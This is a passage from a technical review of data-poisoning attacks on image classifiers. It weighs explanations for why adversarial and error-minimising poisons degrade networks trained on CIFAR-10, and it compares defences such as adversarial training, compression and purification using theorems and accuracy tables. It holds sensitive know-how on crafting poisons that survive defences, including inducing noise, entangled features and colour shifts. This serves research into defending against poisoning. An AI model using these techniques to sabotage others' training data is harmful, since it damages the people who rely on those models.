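A poison does not have this advantage. Its labels match the visible content consistently, so both terms grow at the same rate and the outcome depends on their sizes. Suppose that the training images are exactly orthogonal, have the same length R and are split evenly between the classes. The formula then says that the perturbations outweigh the visible content only if

ε > R/√N

But step 3 requires small perturbations. In this simple case, Kumano and colleagues' condition keeps ε below about R/√(3N), which is too small for the perturbations' effect to dominate. Their first theorem therefore shows that the perturbations contain class features and push a poisoned network toward wrong predictions, but not that this effect is strong enough to make the network fail.

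Kumano and colleagues face the same difficulty with swapped labels and address it in an appendix. They assume that each image is the sum of a robust and a non-robust part, and that a normally trained network uses only the non-robust part. The attack then uses none of its permitted perturbation on the robust part. In the simple case above, this lowers the threshold to r/√N, where r is the length of the non-robust part, and a permitted perturbation can exceed it if r is small enough.

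The appendix also contains an argument that, as the data set grows, the perturbations outweigh the visible content for a certain kind of test image. This argument is less secure than the main theorems. The non-robust part of each image also appears in the visible-content term, with the wrong label, and the main analysis found that the two terms grow together when labels are consistent. With its added assumption, the argument also takes for granted much of what a sceptic would want proved, namely that networks rely on non-robust features.

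### Wide networks and arbitrary data

The orthogonality assumption is hard to satisfy. As Frei and colleagues state it, the assumption implies that the training images are linearly independent, so the number of images cannot exceed the number of values in each image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so it cannot meet the condition.

Later that year, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced this assumption with one about the network. The hidden layer must be very wide, with a number of neurons that grows at least with the square of the number of input values and, for the simplest loss, with the square of the training time. With this width, the theorem allows any data, training time and perturbation length. The perturbations come from a single gradient step against the trained network, a common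 attack, whereas the earlier theorem used an idealised attack on the decision boundary.

The proof relies on lazy training, the tendency of very wide networks to fit their data while each parameter hardly moves. Each hidden neuron in a ReLU network is either on or off for a given input. Training changes a neuron's response by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m as the network's width m grows, so in a wide enough network, almost every neuron that is on for an image before training is still on for it afterward.

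With this pattern fixed, the network's output has a simple form. For a loss that gives every example equal weight throughout training, the sign of the output on z is, apart from small leftover terms, the sign of

f̂(z) = (1/N)·Σₙ yₙ·K(xₙ, z)·(xₙ·z)

Each training image again pushes the output towards its own label. K(xₙ, z) is the chance that a randomly initialised neuron is on for both images, so training images similar to z count for more. The gradient of the output at a training image is a weighted sum of all the training images plus a remainder from the random starting parameters. The weighted sum grows with training time and with the number of input values, so the remainder matters little when training is long and inputs are large. As in the first paper, the attack therefore adds a mixture of training images to each input, but the mixture now varies somewhat between inputs.

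Putting these perturbations into the same formula for a second network gives another function, ĝ(z). For random targets, Kumano and colleagues prove that the second network gives the same answer as the first on any input z that meets three conditions:

- f̂(z) is far enough from zero.
- ĝ(z) is far enough from zero.
- f̂(z) and ĝ(z) have the same sign.

The first two conditions ensure that the leftover terms cannot change either network's answer. Both are easier to meet when inputs have more values, and the second is also easier to meet with longer perturbations and more training images.

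The theorem depends heavily on its third condition, which requires the main parts of the two networks' outputs to agree already. The theorem then guarantees that the networks themselves agree. The condition holds when z is consistently similar to the images of one class and dissimilar to those of the other, and it can fail when the similarities are mixed. So "any data distribution" means that the proof assumes nothing about the data in advance, and it doesn't guarantee that the second network will do well on all data. The theorem also compares the second network's outputs with the first's rather than with the correct labels, so wherever the two agree, the second network repeats the first's mistakes.

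### How large a perturbation must be

Because the second theorem puts no limit on ε, it removes the obstacle that kept the perturbations too weak in the first one. If we ignore the differences between the similarity weights K, we can work out when a class-targeted poison wins. Let c be the average of yₙxₙ over the training images. With two classes of equal size, its length ‖c‖ is half the distance between the two class averages. A network trained on the poisoned images then classifies z by the sign of

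(1 − ε/‖c‖)·(c·z)

The sign reverses when ε exceeds ‖c‖. The perturbations have then moved each class average past the midpoint between the classes, and the victim gives the opposite of the clean network's answer on every input. For orthogonal images of length R, ‖c‖ is R/√N, the threshold found above. The Gaussian model works the same way, one feature at a time.

This requirement is hard to meet with raw pixel values. At 8/255, each class can move eight levels towards the other, so the class averages for a given colour value can swap order only if they start fewer than 16 levels apart. Photographs of aeroplanes and frogs may well differ by more than that in overall brightness or colour. A deep network can also use features computed from many pixels at once, and a small perturbation can change these much more than it changes any single pixel. The same condition for a successful poison may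 apply to such a network, with distances between classes measured in its features instead of in pixels, but the theorems do not cover this case.

### Distance from deep networks

In both papers, the "class features" inside a perturbation are weighted sums of whole training images. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that their wide-network theorem covers only such low-level features, whereas deep networks are thought to use higher-level ones, which attacks then exploit. The theorem also needs far more width than ordinary networks have, because its bound multiplies the square of 3,072, which is over nine million, by further factors. This requirement may be stricter than necessary, since about 100 hidden neurons were enough in their experiments on artificial data.

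Their experiments with deeper networks only partly support the theory. The first paper repeated the relabelling test on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet, a deep convolutional network. With perturbations of length 0.5 and each label moved to the next class, the network reached 42.8% accuracy on clean images, close to the 43.7% reported by Ilyas and colleagues. The network also learned from perturbations confined to 150 of the 1,024 pixels, reaching 54.9% with random targets and 16.8% with the fixed shift. The theory had suggested that even such sparse changes contain class features.

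The first paper also proves that a network can learn from perturbations added to random noise instead of photographs. The proof is cleaner for noise, which has no visible content to interfere. This prediction held on artificial data with 10,000 input values and 10,000 perturbed noise samples, where the second network classified 99% of the original training examples correctly without having seen any of them. It failed on CIFAR-10, where the same procedure gave between 9.7% and 10.2% accuracy, which is chance. Accuracy was 26% to 33% on the simpler images of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

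Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise and natural images are too different, so the network may fail to extract features from one that work on the other. The failure is good evidence that this feature mismatch can matter in deep networks, even when a capable classifier generates the perturbations. It is weaker evidence about poisons, because their perturbations are added to natural photographs.

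Lazy training also differs from practice, since ordinary networks change their internal features substantially as they learn. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) compares lazy training with feature learning in a solvable model of backdoor attacks. Clean accuracy is about 93% in both cases, but the attack always succeeds more often with feature learning. In one setting, it passes a 50% success rate with roughly a tenth as much poisoned data. These figures do not apply to availability attacks, which differ from backdoors, but they make it plausible that a theory based on lazy training underestimates how readily a network learns a planted pattern.

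Gaussian models can also mislead. In *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, Hayes (2020) adversarially trains a linear classifier on the same kind of two-class data. The adversary shifts each feature by ε, which is larger than the feature's average μ, so the training data look completely mislabelled. The classifier can still learn the right answer. Each training step lowers a positive weight by an amount proportional to ε − μ and raises a negative weight by an amount proportional to ε + μ, so the weight keeps crossing zero but spends more time above it than below.

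With a single feature, any positive weight gives the best possible classifier. In one test, Hayes set the perturbation to 20 times the feature's average, and the classifier still reached 84.06% accuracy out of a possible 84.13%. Neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 do not behave this way, and he urges caution about drawing general conclusions from such simple settings. The flipped-feature result is better supported, because it does not depend on the path training takes and because real networks have shown the below-chance accuracy it predicts.

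## Evidence from changing the training

A defence against poisoning changes how the victim model trains or alters the images beforehand, so it can also test what caused the damage. If accuracy recovers once the model can no longer use a certain kind of pattern, the damage probably depended on that kind of pattern.

### A bound on the clean error

Tao and colleagues prove that adversarial training on poisoned data limits the error on clean data. Let x be a clean image with label y, x̂ its poisoned version and L(f(x), y) the loss of a classifier f. The argument has four steps:

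1. The poisoner changes no value by more than ε, so x̂ lies within ε of x.
2. Distance is the same in both directions, so x lies within ε of x̂.
3. Adversarial training with budget ε looks for the input within ε of x̂ that has the highest loss under the label y. The clean image is one of the candidates, so its loss cannot be higher than this maximum: L(f(x), y) ≤ max L(f(x′), y), taken over all x′ within ε of x̂.
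4. Averaging both sides over all images gives the bound: average loss on clean data ≤ average worst-case loss around the poisoned data.

The same holds if we count errors instead of measuring loss. If a network classifies 60% of the poisoned images correctly under every allowed change, it must also classify at least 60% of their clean versions correctly.

The bound holds for any classifier and any poison within the budget, but the defence budget must be at least as large as the poison's, or the clean image may lie outside the region searched. The bound is also useful only if training makes the worst-case loss low. PGD finds a high loss near each image, but not necessarily the highest. A low loss on the training images must also carry over to new ones, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their defence relies on this.

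### Recovery under adversarial training

Adversarial training raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on Tao and colleagues' class-targeted poison from 15.70% to 84.18%. On clean training data, standard training gave 94.62% and adversarial training gave 85.18%, so the defence itself lowered accuracy by more than nine points and the poison lowered it by only one more.

With adversarial training, Fowl and colleagues obtained 83.01% accuracy on their own class-targeted poison, compared with 94.56% for standard training on clean data. They also point out that on clean ImageNet, a larger data set, the defence lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91%. Adversarial training is also slow. With the seven PGD steps that Tao and colleagues used, each update needs seven extra gradient computations.

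*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, by Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), later compared both main kinds of poison. Accuracy was 82.17% after adversarial training on clean data, 77.35% after adversarial training on adversarial poisons and 83.67% after adversarial training on error-minimising ones. The adversarial poisons still lowered accuracy by almost five points, while the error-minimising ones did not lower it.

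In practice, the defence budget can be smaller than the poison's. Tao and colleagues limited the length of each poisoning perturbation to 0.5 and varied the defence budget. A budget of about 0.25 worked best against perturbations made separately for each image, and about 0.1 was enough to greatly weaken class-wide random patterns. The bound guarantees nothing at these smaller budgets, so its condition for recovery is sufficient but not necessary.

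### Why recovery does not identify the cause

Adversarial training uses no clean images, so whatever the network learns about clean dogs must come from the poisoned images. Those images must therefore still contain usable features, which is hard to reconcile with a strong feature-mismatch explanation. A weaker mismatch could still contribute to the damage, because adversarial training also covers the area around each poisoned image, which includes its clean version.

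Adversarial training works against any fragile pattern, whether it is a faint cat texture or meaningless noise, so the recovery is not evidence for mislabelled features over shortcuts. With adversarial training, Tao and colleagues obtained almost the same accuracy against class-wide random patterns (84.57%) as against class-targeted adversarial poisons (84.18%).

In their Gaussian model, a poisoner either flips or strengthens many weak features, and one defence can undo both of these opposite attacks. If the poison has flipped the weak features, the best robust linear classifier ignores them and uses only the robust feature. Its clean accuracy is 84.1% regardless of the number of weak features, even where standard training would give 9%. If the poison has strengthened the weak features, the defence in effect subtracts the added amount. With 10,000 weak features, the accuracy formula gives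 about 92% for the resulting weights, the same as training on clean data.

Adversarial training can also remove a shortcut that is easy to see, such as the handwritten digits that networks used instead of the photographs below them. When Shah and colleagues tried it on those images, limiting the change to each pixel to 0.3, it did not help. Tao and colleagues instead let the adversary change the digit completely but not touch the photograph. On images with random digits, a VGG-16 trained this way was 91.2% accurate, up from 49.1% with standard training. The network was able to learn from the photographs, but did so only when the digit was unreliable.

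### Noise, smoothing and mixed images

Changes to training that need less compute do little against adversarial poisons. Fowl and colleagues tested several on a ResNet-18 trained with their class-targeted poison. Without a defence, the model had 7.25% accuracy.

| Change to the training | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random noise, same budget as the poison | 6.55 |
| Cutout (removes part of each image) | 8.11 |
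| CutMix (pastes in a patch of another image) | 10.09 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 11.94 |
| Mixup (blends two images and their labels) | 15.86 |
| DPSGD (limits gradients and adds noise to them) | 24.61 |
| Adversarial training | 83.01 |

Adding random noise as large as the perturbations hardly hides the pattern, because the noise's effects inside a network mostly cancel. Tao and colleagues also found that training with random noise on their class-targeted poison raised accuracy only from 15.70% to 17.32%. Unlike random noise, adversarial training adds a perturbation of the same size aimed at whatever the network currently relies on.

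Cutout and CutMix leave most of each image intact, so most of the perturbation, which covers the whole image, remains. Mixup blends the labels in the same proportion as the images, so the link between perturbation and label remains too. The failure of these augmentations shows that the pattern is spread widely and hard to disrupt by chance, but not what it contains.

### Compression and purification

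Some other ways of altering the images work much better, and they affect error-minimising and adversarial poisons differently. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences on both types of poison. The table shows a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Defence | Error-minimising | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.26 | 31.41 |
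| Adversarial training | 69.72 | 82.81 |
| Conversion to grayscale | 89.09 | 20.99 |
| JPEG compression | 78.91 | 81.32 |
| Diffusion purification (ECLIPSE) | 82.07 | 86.33 |
| Random matrix transformation (COIN) | 19.49 | 78.24 |
| Orthogonal projection | 64.37 | 46.35 |
| Adversarial augmentation (UEraser) | 82.08 | 66.46 |

Converting the training images to grayscale removes almost all the damage from the error-minimising poison but none from the adversarial one. COIN, which distorts images with random matrices, has the opposite effect, so the two poisons must rely on different kinds of pattern. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences to spatial frequency. Grayscale conversion acts on coarse, low-frequency patterns such as broad colour shifts, whereas JPEG compression and adversarial training mainly suppress fine, high-frequency ones.

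The difference may come from the models used to craft the poisons. The initially untrained network used for an error-minimising poison may respond first to simple colour differences, whereas the fully trained network used for an adversarial poison also responds to fine textures. JPEG compression may work on both because it rounds away small details and usually stores colour less precisely than brightness. The rounding may also be why JPEG compression succeeds where Gaussian smoothing fails. Rounding can erase a fine pattern, whereas smoothing weakens it in the same way in every image, so a network can learn the weakened version.

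Wrong-class features do not seem to explain why grayscale conversion fails on adversarial poisons. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested a poison of their own that combines ordinary pixel perturbations with a uniform colour shift for each class, both of which push images towards the same wrong classes. With only the pixel perturbations, accuracy was 18.68% after grayscale conversion and 78.43% after COIN, much as with adversarial poisons. With only the colour shifts, accuracy was 70.93% after grayscale conversion and 25.29% after COIN. How well these defences work therefore seems to depend on the form of the pattern rather than on the class it points to.

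Orthogonal projection, a method from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, is more informative about the cause. It fits a linear classifier to the poisoned images, then removes from each image the directions the classifier uses. Accuracy rises by 46 points on error-minimising poisons but by only 15 on adversarial ones. On class-wide random patterns it rises from 17.89% to 89.39%. A linear cue therefore accounts for most of the damage from class-wide noise and much of the damage from error-minimising poisons, but apparently less of the damage from adversarial poisons. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that a linear classifier fits whole error-minimising images far better than adversarial ones.

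Diffusion purification gives the best result on adversarial poisons, 86.33%. It adds noise to an image and uses a generative model to reconstruct a natural-looking version. However, a generative model trained on clean images can add information that the poisoned images lack. JPEG compression can't add information about what dogs or ships look like, so its result of 81.32% is better evidence that the visible content of the poisoned images is still usable.

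### Adversarial augmentation

UEraser applies adversarial training to ordinary image edits. Early in training, it makes several randomly edited copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. An edit that destroys the pattern the network relies on usually raises the loss, so the method tends to select such edits without identifying the pattern.

*A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) reports that UEraser reached 88.39% accuracy when training on adversarial poisons and 83.88% on error-minimising ones. These figures are about four and eight points lower, respectively, than the 91.93% it reached when training on clean data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured a similar figure for error-minimising poisons but only 66.46% for adversarial ones. Training length may explain part of the difference between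 the two papers' adversarial results, since Dang and colleagues trained for 200 passes and the other paper's standard routine used 80. If so, networks need longer to unlearn the adversarial pattern, or to learn the visible features once the edits have disrupted that pattern.

Dang and colleagues also developed a method that uses gradients to search for damaging edits. They ran the search against a network already trained on error-minimising poison. The resulting edits gave 80.0% accuracy on that poison but only 22.10% on autoregressive noise, where UEraser reached 89.36%. Evidently, edits tuned to one poison can leave another's cue intact. On NTGA, another earlier poison, the same edits gave 54.95%, and repeating the search on NTGA raised accuracy to 85.88%.

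They also report 80.0% for adversarial poisons and suggest that the edits transfer well because both poisons are linearly separable. That figure needs checking because the paper gives the same pair of results for both poisons (80.0% with gradient search and 77.29% with random search), which looks like a copying error. UEraser's results do not have this problem.

### Mixtures with clean data

Fowl and colleagues replaced part of the poisoned set with clean images, left the perturbations in the rest, and compared the resulting models with models trained on the clean part alone. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent.

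| Clean share | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, with poisons | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, with poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30 | 85.34 | 45.18 | 47.81 |
| 20% | 87.90 | 88.23 | 53.48 | 54.24 |
| 50% | 92.48 | 92.20 | 62.79 | 61.20 |
| 80% | 93.90 | 93.65 | 64.65 | 63.95 |

The poisoned images help slightly when a tenth of the training data is clean and do slight harm when half or more is clean. Fowl and colleagues conclude that the victim would have done about as well by discarding them. That is enough for an owner who wants to make data useless, but it is a serious weakness for a saboteur, because 5,000 clean images are enough to raise accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 6% to 85%.

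The feature-mismatch explanation predicts that poisoned images add almost nothing, which is close to the result. The shortcut explanation predicts something similar, because a network can quickly fit the poisoned images by their cue. Most of the remaining loss then comes from the clean images, and the network can reduce it only by learning features that clean images have. The three-point gain at 10% suggests that the network also learns something useful from the poisoned images, which a strict mismatch would not allow.

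Networks trained on these mixtures classify most clean images correctly, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the mislabelled-features explanation. If nine tenths of a training set really had systematically swapped labels, a network should learn the swapped labels, since they would be nine times as common as the correct ones.

A poisoned image of a dog still has the visible shape of a dog, although a network trained only on poisons makes little use of it. Once the training set includes clean ships labelled "ship", faint ship features appear under both "dog" and "ship", and the visible shape distinguishes the two cases. Mislabelled features can therefore explain the collapse after training on a fully poisoned set, but only if the network can learn to discount them when clean images pair the same features with the correct label.

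Tao and colleagues added clean images to poisoned images of house numbers from SVHN, and accuracy improved under both standard and adversarial training. They recommend combining clean data with adversarial training.

### Inducing noise and larger perturbations

In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) designed a poison against adversarial training. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fragile features, so they tried to alter robust ones. They alternated between two steps. In one, they adversarially trained a crafting model to assign the poisoned images to a chosen wrong class. In the other, they updated the perturbations to make those images easier to assign to that class. By default, the wrong class was the next one in the list of classes. The images kept their original labels in the finished training set.

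The perturbations may be as large as 32/255, while the usual defence allows only 8/255. A clean image can then lie far outside the region that adversarial training searches, so this attack violates the bound's assumption. The table shows a ResNet-18's percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after adversarial training with different perturbation budgets.

| Defence budget | Clean training data | Inducing noise |
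|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.62 | 18.05 |
| 4/255 | 90.17 | 22.16 |
| 8/255 | 85.14 | 56.52 |
| 16/255 | 67.94 | 67.36 |
| 32/255 | 34.50 | 32.53 |

At 8/255, the network resisted PGD on more than 95% of the poisoned training images, yet it classified only 56.52% of clean test images correctly. When the defence budget matches the poison's, the poison lowers accuracy by only two points. At that budget, however, adversarial training gives poor accuracy even on clean data, and the bound applies again but guarantees very little. Of the budgets tested, 16/255 worked best against such large perturbations, although it does not satisfy the bound's condition.

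Wang, Wang and Wang first crafted poisons at 32/255 with ordinary and adversarially trained models. The ordinary model's poisons barely affected an adversarially trained victim's resistance to attack, while the robust model's poisons reduced it from about 50% to 30%. Earlier, though, poison crafted with a robust model had been weak against standard training at 8/255. These results are evidence that the larger budget lets the poisoner change robust features substantially, and that adversarial training makes the victim depend on those features.

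The effect also depended on the target class. Moving images towards random, least likely or most easily confused classes had little effect, whereas using a fixed target for each class lowered the victim's resistance to between 30% and 35%. The mislabelled-features explanation predicts this, because only fixed targets consistently pair one class's features with another class's label. But fixed targets also make the perturbation a more reliable cue, so shortcuts could also explain the result.

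### Attacks on robustness instead of clean accuracy

Tao and colleagues showed in 2022 that a poison can weaken an adversarially trained model without lowering its clean accuracy. They used a model with slight adversarial training to craft hypocritical perturbations, which strengthen features of an image's own class. Both the poison and the defence had a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy rose from 82.17% to 88.07%, but accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, fell from 46.99% to 35.44%.

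In the Gaussian model, the poison strengthens every weak feature by ε, and the defence assumes an attack will weaken each one by ε. The two cancel, so the best robust classifier for the poisoned data is the accurate but fragile one that standard training would produce on clean data.

The bound covers loss on clean images, not on perturbed test images, so this attack neither breaks its assumptions nor shows that it is loose. Adversarial training with a budget of 2ε also limits the worst-case loss within ε of a clean image, because any input that close to the image lies within 2ε of its poisoned version. Tao and colleagues found that 1.5 to 1.75 times the poison's budget was enough in practice.

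### Entangled features and colour shifts

Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, perturbed training images to lower the clean accuracy of adversarially trained models. The perturbations give images of different classes similar features in a robust model. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 for both the poison and the adversarial training, clean accuracy fell by about 13 points.

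The attack satisfies the bound's assumptions, so the bound still holds, but it guarantees little. If the classes overlap, a network cannot achieve a low worst-case loss on the poisoned data, so the bound allows a high clean loss too. Unlike class-targeted poisons, which rely on a class swap, this poison works more by making the classes harder to separate than by teaching a wrong association.

The 2026 poison of Wang, Zhang and colleagues does more damage by going beyond the pixel budget. Its pixel perturbations stay within 8/255, but it also shifts the images' colours, and only measures of image similarity limit the size of that shift. Adversarial training left a ResNet-18 with 24.96% accuracy on the combined poison. In a separate comparison, accuracy after adversarial training was 78.91% with the pixel perturbations alone and 42.47% with the colour shift alone. The colour shift therefore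 causes most of the damage.

Normalising each image's colour channels to counter the colour shift, and then applying JPEG compression, gave 67.97% accuracy, compared with 28.88% for JPEG compression alone.
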